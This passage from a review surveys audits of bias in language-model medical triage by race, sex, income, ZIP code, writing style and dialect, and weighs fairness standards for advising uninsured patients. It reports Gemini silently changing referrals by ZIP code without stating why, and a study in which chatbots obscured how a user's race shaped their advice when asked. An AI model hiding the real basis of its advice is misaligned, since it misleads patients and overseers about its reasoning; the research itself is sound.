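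Pairing can't make up for a shortage of cases. Asking a model about the same asthma attack 1,000 times gives a precise result for that attack but little information about strokes. Young and Matthews therefore treated each case as a single piece of evidence in their larger study. With six cases, the most extreme possible result is that all six differences point the same way, which has a probability of 2/64, or 0.031, of happening by chance. Multiplying by seven to correct for the seven comparisons gives 0.22, so the six cases alone could not have produced a significant result. Most of the evidence had to come from the 50 clinician-written cases.

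### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product itself in January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote two vignettes for each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. In half of the 60 vignettes, termed edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

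Each vignette appeared in 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The patient was either Black or White and either a man or a woman. Some patients mentioned a barrier to care, such as poor insurance or a lack of transport, and some passed on another person's opinion of their symptoms.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses (17.0%) and White patients in 16 of 112 (14.3%). Most of the 960 responses came from vignettes that did not count toward this comparison. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about eight points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The results for sex were similar, and barriers to care had no significant effect, but these intervals were also wide.

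In one scenario, a 23-year-old man has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and supplies his test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in four of the eight versions that described him as Black and one of the eight that described him as White. These numbers are too small to show that race affected the triage. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 28% of the time.

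Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have protections against bias that general-purpose models lack. Their data can't support that, because the interval includes a 14-point gap, which would be a serious failure.

Other people's opinions had a much clearer effect. In edge cases, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when there was a comment such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, or raising a false alarm, compared with 3.3% without one. After adjustment for differences between vignettes, the odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high (interval 3.7 to 36.6). Just over half of all shifts were toward less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Still, an effect like this could produce unequal advice without any mention of race or sex if families play down some patients' symptoms more than others'.

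### Whether the test format caused the failures

The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies that Hua and colleagues cite also comes from the ChatGPT Health test. It represents 33 of 64 answers, all about either ketoacidosis or a severe asthma attack, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the assistant under-triaged none of the 128 cases.

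Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, raise a different objection, that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health under conditions patients don't impose. It had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five general-purpose models 17 scenarios, both in this exam format and as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages.

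They then isolated the effect of having to answer with a letter by presenting one asthma case 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash's count rose from six to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from zero to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

This shows that a forced choice can make some models appear much less safe than they do when they answer in their own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so their study doesn't show that the format caused that product's failures. In their tests with the original prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the ketoacidosis cases, even though it had to pick a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of the asthma versions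 and nine of the ketoacidosis versions. Removing the restrictions from these prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

The study has other weaknesses too. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios, and two of the models being tested also classified the free-text answers. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, though this evidence doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower. The 70% accuracy with ordinary messages is not reassuring.

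The objection matters less for race and sex. The format was the same for every patient, so it can't create a gap if identity has no effect. It could still hide a gap, because a letter doesn't show whether the explanation sounded urgent or casual. It could also exaggerate one, if a slight change in the model's judgement changes the answer from one letter to the next.

### Audits that found differences

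Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a much larger audit by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health. The models sometimes made different recommendations for the same case depending on the patient's race, housing, income or LGBTQIA+ identity, and the researchers found no medical justification for the differences.

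Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports a six- to sevenfold excess in mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients. Income also affected testing, with more scans for patients described as rich. A sixfold excess is large enough to matter to an individual patient, but an audit of this size can also find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter.

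A later study with some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in digestive illness. Ten models answered four questions about 100 invented patients, giving 136,000 answers in total. The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. For Black transgender women, the odds of a referral were 1.5 times those for the same patient with no background given, and for homeless Black patients they were 1.63 times. If a model referred 20% of patients without a stated background, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%. A referral may help someone who wants it, but it can also lead a doctor to attribute bowel symptoms to stress.

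The problem also appears in Chinese models. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 19 published cases. Changing the patient's sex affected how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in eight cases, and changing ethnicity affected it in seven, but no sex or ethnic group consistently did worse. The models were more likely to recommend pain medication for men.

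Liu and colleagues also asked the models to invent typical patients. Of the patients with high blood pressure that Baidu's Ernie invented, 79% were men, compared with 42% in national data. Earlier research had found similar stereotypes in GPT-4. Inventing a patient is a different task from advising one, so this is only indirect evidence about advice.

Telling a model to ignore a patient's background doesn't reliably work. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) instructed ten models to disregard race, language, insurance and similar details when judging how urgently children needed care, then added one such detail at a time. One small general-purpose model still changed its urgency rating in 16% of comparisons. After the researchers trained it on triage cases, the share fell to 5.3%. Larger models and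 models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

The largest effect of sex appears in a test written in a patient's own words. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a message from someone who has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can be a sign of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong changed only the writer's age and sex, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency department.

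| Age | Gemini 3.5 Flash: men / women | Claude Sonnet 4.6: men / women | GPT-5.4-mini: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% / 0% | 97% / 7% | 67% / 7% |
| 38 | 33% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 93% / 73% |
| 65 | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The gaps at age 25 are too large to be noise. Wong traces them to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull that has no evident cause and mainly affects women of childbearing age. The models tended to settle on this diagnosis for young women and to mention a possible tumour or other mass more often for young men. Claude named the condition for every 25-year-old, but for the men it also listed a mass in 29 of 30 answers.

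The models were right that the condition is more common in young women. Wong argues that this should not have changed the advice, because the condition can cause permanent vision loss and the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever their cause. The argument is persuasive, but Wong did not ask clinicians which patients should go to an emergency department. The models had only three options, and many answers that chose a doctor's appointment for women also called for prompt assessment. All the answers respond to a single message, so they don't show how often this happens with other symptoms.

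### Checking advice against what happened to patients

Most audits can show that advice changed but not which version was right. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this by using real patients whose outcomes were on record. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and paired patients who seemed about equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient in each pair should go first. Given neutral clinical information, all three picked the higher-risk patient well above chance.

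The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the model switched away from the patient who later deteriorated. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). A history of frequent emergency visits caused this switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies caused it in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

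Results were worse with stigmatising wording than with neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in facts, though. One neutral description was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatising counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which a doctor would treat as a different medical situation.

Sun and colleagues found negative descriptions more often in Black patients' notes. An assistant that reads linked medical records and gives such descriptions too much weight could therefore disadvantage Black patients even if it ignores race completely. An audit that changed only the race label would not detect this problem.

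Real outcomes are not a perfect standard either. Quick treatment may have kept a patient from getting worse, and the study would then count that patient as the less urgent of the two. If staff were slower to treat some groups, the outcomes will reflect that too.

### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains some of the conflict. The 50 clinician-written pain cases come from Q-Pain, a 2021 test on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. The models that Young and Matthews ran on the same cases in 2026 mostly did not. Companies now train their models to respond carefully when someone mentions race or sex, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to do. But Wong still found large gaps in models from 2026. Results also go out of date quickly. The ChatGPT Health test, for example, predates the product's July revision.

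The effect also depends on the type of decision. Sex is a poor guide to how much a broken leg hurts, but it changes the likelihood of some diagnoses, and a model can give that too much weight. Mental health referrals leave more room for stereotypes than a choice between two doses of a drug. Some effects may appear only when race and sex are considered together. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined both in emergency triage and found gaps between particular combinations of the two. An audit that averages over all women or all Black patients could miss these gaps.

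Most audits state the patient's identity outright, which is the cue most likely to make a model avoid biased answers. Real patients more often reveal it through proxies such as a name, a postcode or the way they write. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 proxies, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discriminatory effects on triage.

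Using names to indicate a patient's race or sex can also mislead researchers. In the first part of the pain audit, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of patients with White men's names. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name used, the researchers might have mistaken a quirk of that name for an effect of race.

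The wording of the prompts is another reason for caution in applying these results to patients. Young and Matthews, Levartovsky and colleagues, and the UT Southwestern team all gave models the kind of organised information a clinician would record, but patients usually have no blood results or vital signs to offer. When Ramaswamy and colleagues included such findings, ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. With less medical information, a model may rely more on the patient's age and sex, and Wong suggests that this may have widened the gaps between young men and women. An assistant that asked follow-up questions might narrow these gaps, but nobody has yet tested this with Wong's message.

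The audits define bias differently. Many count any change in advice as a failure, even when either answer would be medically acceptable, as with most of the shifts in ChatGPT Health's edge cases. The UT Southwestern study counted only changes that favoured the wrong patient. Equal advice can also be poor. In the first part of the pain audit, Meta's Llama 3.2 gave identical pain ratings to men and women of every race. But it chose the high opioid dose in more than 90% of the clinician-written cases, although the clinician had chosen the low dose in all of them.

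## Poverty in the prompt: sensible adjustment or stereotype?

Income is a harder case than race or sex because it can affect whether a patient is able to follow the advice. An uninsured person may not be able to get the appointment an assistant recommends, which is a reason to suggest something else. But an assistant may also guess that someone is poor and change its advice without telling them. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) looked for both effects, using the same headache message as in the audit of age and sex.

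### One headache, several incomes

Wong sent the message to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between an emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care. In one part of the experiment, the patient added a sentence about insurance, work or housing, and each model answered each version 30 times.

Gemini sent 23% of patients to an emergency department when they said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and 73% when they were uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude sent 63% when they had private insurance from a finance job and 100% when they had no insurance. GPT's rates ranged from 87% to 100%.

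Wong concludes that all three models refer poorer patients more often. The evidence is good for Gemini and Claude but weak for GPT, whose lowest and highest rates both came from uninsured patients. Comparing the highest and lowest of several small groups also exaggerates differences. If GPT's true rate were 95% for everyone, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 10 percentage points, close to the 13 that Wong found. If the true rate were 50%, chance would produce a spread of a little over 20 points, still far less than Gemini's 50 or Claude's 37.

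Gemini rated the illness as about equally serious whatever the patient's stated circumstances, with average severity ratings between 7.8 and 8.0, but it sent rich and poor patients to different places for care.

In the other part of the experiment, patients gave only a US ZIP code. Wong used census data on household income to choose six pairs of richer and poorer areas, and ran each ZIP code 150 times on Gemini.

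| Area | Median household income: richer / poorer ZIP code | Gemini's emergency referrals: richer / poorer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $158,677 / $24,086 | 60.7% / 76.7% | 16.0 |
| Washington, DC | $140,996 / $58,296 | 63.3% / 76.0% | 12.7 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | $242,006 / $52,049 | 58.0% / 70.7% | 12.7 |
| Houston | $229,267 / $39,211 | 58.0% / 68.0% | 10.0 |
| Philadelphia | $99,644 / $31,034 | 72.0% / 82.0% | 10.0 |
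| Chicago | $125,675 / $34,030 | 70.0% / 77.3% | 7.3 |
| All six pairs | | 63.7% / 75.1% | 11.4 |

A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. It was about the same size, at 11.9 points, when Wong made Gemini's answers less random, although the Philadelphia pair no longer fitted the pattern. The gap also appeared for little-known ZIP codes in Houston and Chicago, so the ZIP codes' fame doesn't explain it. However, ZIP codes also differ in racial make-up and population density, and Wong did not separate these from income.

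The other two models showed no reliable effect. Claude's gap was −0.1 points. GPT's was 2.0 points, but poorer areas had the higher referral rate in only two of the six pairs. These results offer limited reassurance because both models almost certainly sent nearly everyone to an emergency department, so a poor ZIP code could hardly raise the rate. With 480 answers on each side, gaps this small could have the p-values Wong reports (0.31 and 0.03) only if nearly every answer was the same. A rich ZIP code could still have lowered the rate, as private insurance did for Claude, so the lack of such a drop is evidence in Claude's favour.

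None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to messages with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. The answers cited the same medical warning signs for rich and poor areas. A reviewer reading the explanations would find nothing wrong, because the difference shows only when someone counts the recommendations.

The experiment has one author and covers one set of symptoms. A trial with abdominal symptoms could not show a difference because every answer recommended emergency care. Wong tested cheaper models that companies might use for large numbers of patients, not the strongest ones, and had no clinicians judge which advice was right. The way a patient reveals a trait may also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements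 and earlier conversations. Different cues led to different conclusions about bias, and the most explicit ones had stronger effects. The study did not test income, but its results are a reason not to generalise from a single sentence about a ZIP code.

### Telling the model to ignore circumstances

Wong then added a short instruction for the models to assess urgency independently of the patient's job, insurance and address, and to base the rating on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. A developer could include an instruction like this in every conversation.

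With this instruction, the spread between stated circumstances fell from 37 points to 0 for Claude, from 50 to 17 for Gemini and from 13 to 7 for GPT. Gemini's ZIP-code gap fell from 11.4 points to 5.8, though it narrowed in five pairs and widened in the Bay Area. A developer therefore can't assume an instruction that works in one test will work in another.

The improvement may also have little to do with ignoring income. Telling a model to consider the worst plausible cause should raise emergency referrals for everyone, and gaps shrink as all the rates approach 100%. Wong did not test the two parts of the instruction separately. Sending everyone with this headache to emergency care may be right, but the same instruction could cause many unnecessary hospital visits among people with milder symptoms.

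### Evidence from other models and tasks

Results from other audits are mixed on whether models favour poorer patients. In the study of children's triage by Aljohani and colleagues, one small model showed the same pattern as Gemini. Adding that a child came from a high-income neighbourhood lowered the urgency rating in 14.5% of cases and raised it in 1.7%, while adding a low-income neighbourhood lowered it in 3.1% and raised it in 8.5%. But one version of Google's medical model MedGemma tended to lower its rating when a detail about income, insurance or housing was added, whether the detail suggested wealth or poverty. It lowered the rating in 37% of these comparisons and raised it in fewer than 4%.

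A preference for less privileged patients also appeared when care was scarce. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 chat model choose which of two patients should get a service such as an earlier specialist appointment. They told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. A patient with a high-status job, such as a chief executive or surgeon, had a 30.5% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical patient in hourly work. Gandhi and Balas accept that people with different ethical views might judge some of these preferences differently. They object mainly to the model applying them without explanation.

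Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of barriers to care in their test of ChatGPT Health, but they combined problems with insurance, transport and work, so they could have missed an effect specific to insurance.

Some results favour richer patients. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to act as an insurer's reviewer and choose how surgeons would repair a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. The options were a flap of tissue from the forearm or a cheaper skin graft. On average, the model approved the flap in 44% of answers for five rich Californian ZIP codes and 36% for five poor ones, but the highest rate, 64%, was for a poor part of Los Angeles. When the prompt stated the patient's social status directly, low-status patients got the flap more often in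 three of four racial groups. Adding details about the tumour raised approval to at least 98% for every combination of race and status, but the added text also included a statement that the flap would give better results.

A higher referral rate is not always good for the patient, either. Three Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were 4.5 percentage points more likely to refer uninsured patients to another facility than insured ones, and 0.8 points more likely to refer low-income patients than high-income ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal to treat people who might not pay. In the digestive cases that Levartovsky and colleagues used, the odds of a mental health referral were about 1.5 times as high for low-income or unemployed patients as for patients with no stated background. Difficulty getting an appointment can't explain that difference, or why the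 models Omar and colleagues tested recommended extra scans for rich patients.

### The argument for adjusting advice to a patient's means

The argument for sending poorer patients to emergency departments more often is that they get follow-up care less easily and emergency departments have to see them, so an emergency referral is safer for them than advice to make an appointment. Wong suggests that the models have learned an association of this kind, but this is a guess from the direction of the results, since it never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

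Poorer patients probably get follow-up care less easily. *Transportation as a Barrier to Health Care Access*, a study of US patients with knee arthritis, found that transport problems were more likely to delay care for people with low incomes, public insurance or no insurance. But incomes vary within a ZIP code, so a patient from a poor area may not be poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people in a poor area and 5% in a rich one can't get an appointment within a week. An assistant that judged access by area alone would wrongly assume that the other 80% in the poor area lacked it, and would miss the 5% in the rich area who also lacked it. This objection is much weaker when a patient writes "I'm uninsured", although some uninsured people have a clinic they can use.

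US law requires most hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and to stabilise an emergency, whether or not the person can pay. But the hospital can still send a bill, and Wong points out that the cost of unnecessary visits falls hardest on the poorer patients whom this advice sends there. Emergency care may not solve the problem of follow-up either. If a scan rules out immediate danger, the patient may leave with instructions to book a neurology appointment, the kind they couldn't get before.

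Whether or not these symptoms need urgent assessment, a patient's means can justify a different place of care but not a different level of urgency. Whether an emergency referral is safer for poorer patients in particular depends on whether an appointment would be safe for anyone with these symptoms. If Wong is right that every patient with them needs urgent assessment, Gemini under-triaged many people from rich areas, and differences in access to care don't justify that. If clinicians decided instead that a visit within a day was enough, an insured patient could see their own doctor, while an uninsured patient might need a walk-in clinic or an emergency department, but both would still need to be seen within a day.

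Even a sensible adjustment is a problem if the patient doesn't know about it. A doctor who says "I'm sending you to the emergency department because you don't have a regular doctor" gives the patient a chance to reply that they do. Gemini's answers gave patients no such chance. Asking a chatbot about its assumptions may not help either. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that a user's race influenced chatbots' recommendations, but that the chatbots' replies obscured this when users asked.

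Correcting a wrong assumption can also fail. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave three small open models conversations about foods, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. Like Chen and colleagues, they read the models' estimates of the user from internal activity. The stereotypes affected estimates of gender and race most. For some groups, the wrong estimate persisted even though the user had stated their identity at the start. Stored memory could carry such assumptions into later conversations. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on identical emotional situations and found that their interpretations varied with the user profile in memory. An assistant that remembers a patient as uninsured may keep adjusting its advice after the patient has found a job with insurance.

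### Three ways to answer an uninsured patient

The fairness standards favour different answers when an uninsured person describes symptoms that a doctor should see within a day. The assistant could ignore the lack of insurance and say "see a doctor within a day", as it would to anyone. It could send the person to an emergency department without explaining why. Or it could say that they need to be seen within a day, ask whether they have somewhere to go, and name affordable options such as a community health centre, with the emergency department as a fallback.

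| Response | Same advice | Same accuracy | Same benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the lack of insurance | Yes | Yes, for the same symptoms | No, if uninsured patients can't get the appointment |
| Silently change the advice | No | No, because uninsured patients get more false alarms | Possibly, if the assumption about access is right |
| Keep the urgency fixed, then ask about and name affordable options | Yes for urgency, but the practical help differs | Yes, for the same symptoms | Most likely, if the options exist and the patient can use them |

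An assistant that ignores insurance status gives insured and uninsured patients the same advice. It would therefore score perfectly on a counterfactual audit, which changes only the patient's insurance status and checks whether the advice changes. But if 90 of every 100 insured patients can get an appointment in time and only 50 of every 100 uninsured patients can, the same advice to book one helps insured patients far more.

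The best defence of changing the advice comes from benefit fairness, the requirement that patients who would gain equally from going to hospital be equally likely to be sent there. An uninsured patient with nowhere else to go gains more from an emergency department than someone who can see their own doctor tomorrow, so different referral rates can be fair. Benefit fairness even allows the use of a ZIP code, because the decision-maker estimates each patient's gain from whatever they know. But asking "Can you see a doctor tomorrow?" would give a much better estimate, and the patient would know what the advice depends on.

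The best of the three responses is to keep the urgency fixed and ask about options. This treats the patient's circumstances as a reason for practical help without changing the medical judgement. The AI should tell someone who may be having a stroke to call an ambulance before asking any question about insurance.

*Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that models can offer affordable options more evenly. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model 108 invented profiles in which people with the same health needs had different incomes, insurance or home counties. They scored each exercise plan by how much it relied on money, transport, equipment and a gym. The average score was about 2.1, and plans for people in richer counties scored 0.31 points higher. When the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes and offer low-cost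 alternatives wherever possible, that gap fell to 0.14, and the gap between insured and uninsured people fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

In a smaller comparison, the instruction narrowed the gap between richer and poorer settings for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, but not for GLM-5, a Chinese model, although it made that model's plans cheaper on average. Cheaper plans could also be worse. Only 4.6% of DeepSeek's low-cost plans met basic guidelines on the amount and intensity of exercise, compared with 25% when the instruction asked only for plans that followed the guidelines. Generating both kinds of plan and choosing the cheaper one that met the guidelines, where there was one, brought the share back to 25% and kept the smaller gap. An assistant that names affordable care would need a similar check that the cheaper option is medically adequate.

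Wong's experiment can't show whether current assistants already respond this way, because the models had to choose an action from a single message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues made the same objection to the ChatGPT Health test. A fairer test would let the assistant ask what care the patient can get. Evaluators would then check that the urgency of its advice stayed the same and that the places it named would accept someone without insurance.

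## Writing style, dialect and language

Spelling, vocabulary and choice of language vary between groups, so they can act as proxies for race, sex or income. This can lead to unequal care if a model infers from the wording who is writing or where they live and adjusts its advice accordingly. Care can also be unequal without any such inference, because a model may interpret some messages less accurately when they differ greatly from most of the medical text it was trained on.

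In the second case, a model can treat every informal writer alike and still serve one group worse. Suppose an informal style lowers accuracy by d percentage points, and that shares s(A) and s(B) of two groups write that way. The gap in accuracy between the groups is then:

gap = (s(A) − s(B)) × d

If informal writing lowers the assistant's accuracy by 10 points, and 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B write informally, the assistant will be four points less accurate for Group A than for Group B.

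### Typos, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of patients' messages but not their medical content. They made nine altered versions of each of 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit health posts. Some had typos, extra spaces or no capital letters, as a message from someone with limited English or little computer experience might. Others made the writer sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe") or emotional ("wow", "really"), and two swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version. One of them, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each answer advised self-care, a visit to a clinician, or a test or other resource.

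The table covers the advice on self-care. Each figure is in percentage points above the noise floor.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice switched to self-care | Advice wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
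| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Gourabathina and colleagues summarise the first column as a shift of about 7–9%. That figure includes changes in both directions, though Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reported it as an increase in advice to self-manage. Switches to self-care rose by about five percentage points, and mistaken switches to self-care rose by about four. These figures leave out switches away from self-care, so the net increase in self-care advice could be smaller.

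Women fared worse on several measures. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the alterations, the models were also more likely to wrongly drop advice to see a clinician when the patient was a woman. Gaps remained when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

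Later work by some of the same researchers complicates the claim that informal writing leads to less care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and changes in wording often made this worse. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), models recommended self-care far less often than the 36 medical students who judged the same cases. The studies used different models and ways of asking, so they don't settle whether models more often recommend too much care or too little. The 2025 paper itself claims only that advice changes with wording, not that any particular change will reliably reduce care.

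The evidence that models are less consistent than doctors is stronger. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of unaltered decisions, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's tone was made more emotional. Because the rewriting might have changed something medically important, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over all the alterations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point. Google's MedGemma lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate model before the alterations.

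All of these models are now old, and language models wrote many of the altered messages. Real patients may also combine several of these features in one message, which none of the experiments tested.

### Whole cases in a patient's voice

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had a Gemini model rewrite each entire case in three voices. The first was a clinician's, the second described the illness through the patient's money and work troubles, and the third described it through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automated check compared the facts in each version with the original, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found no facts missing or altered.

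Twelve open models then answered the questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the second voice and 53.1% for the third. On average, the patients' voices led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's. Every model did worse with the patients' voices. The drop in accuracy was not detectably smaller for larger models, although the largest had only 24 billion parameters.

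One case concerns a patient with frontotemporal dementia, which affects behaviour and language. In the clinician's version, the patient has no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the third voice, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. They apparently took the mention of spirits as a symptom, even though the patient denied seeing any.

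The retellings in patients' voices were also more than twice as long as the clinician's, used the first person and often added relevant details, such as a home remedy. Neither length nor the amount of added detail explained the accuracy gap. In 84 cases, the Gemini model had pasted the full original text after the patient's story about money and work. Accuracy in these cases was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinician's version, so missing facts can't fully explain the gap.

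Singh and colleagues could not rule out that a difference in settings affected their results, because they set the Gemini model to write more randomly for the patients' voices than for the clinician's and made no neutral version with the same setting. The voices may also be unlike those of real patients. The physicians rated the third voice as less realistic than the clinician's (4.2 against 4.9 out of 5), and nobody from the communities it might represent reviewed it.

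### Remedies for the gap between voices

Singh and colleagues tested several ways of closing the gap, using the 11 models that could carry out all of them. The simplest was to instruct the model to ignore how the patient describes symptoms. The method that best narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy had the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case, then answer from the rewritten version alone. A variant had the model fill in a fixed form instead of writing prose.

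| Method | Accuracy, clinician's voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning plus the instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fill in a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

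The form is a clear case of levelling down, since it halved the gap but made the models less accurate for everyone. The instruction to ignore the patient's voice also levelled down, on a small scale, because it lowered accuracy for the clinician's voice and left accuracy for patients' voices unchanged.

Rewriting raised accuracy for patients' voices by 3.9 points, but step-by-step reasoning raised it just as much and also improved answers to the clinician's version. Rewriting has the smaller gap only because it did not improve those answers. On these figures, someone who cares most about the worst-served patients would have no reason to prefer it. Rewriting and then reasoning step by step, which Singh and colleagues suggest but did not test, might do better than either method alone.

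Rewriting also introduces errors. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and that age was typically wrong by eight years. Between a fifth and a third contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original account visible to the clinician, but no clinician is involved when a patient uses a consumer assistant. The assistant could instead show the patient its summary and ask whether anything is wrong, though this would work best for patients who read well.

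### Dialect

Research on dialect began outside medicine. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes the best-known work, in which Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models described African Americans fairly positively when race was stated but judged them negatively when only features of African American English suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training had improved how the models talked about race but had not removed the prejudice that dialect triggered.

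Training data may be part of the cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which rate answers during training, also often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

Later models still show dialect bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested housing-related judgements in four varieties of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety, and it was hard to detect from the models' written answers alone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly. A hospital system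 that ranks incoming messages by urgency might make such comparisons, though an assistant that answers one patient at a time does not.

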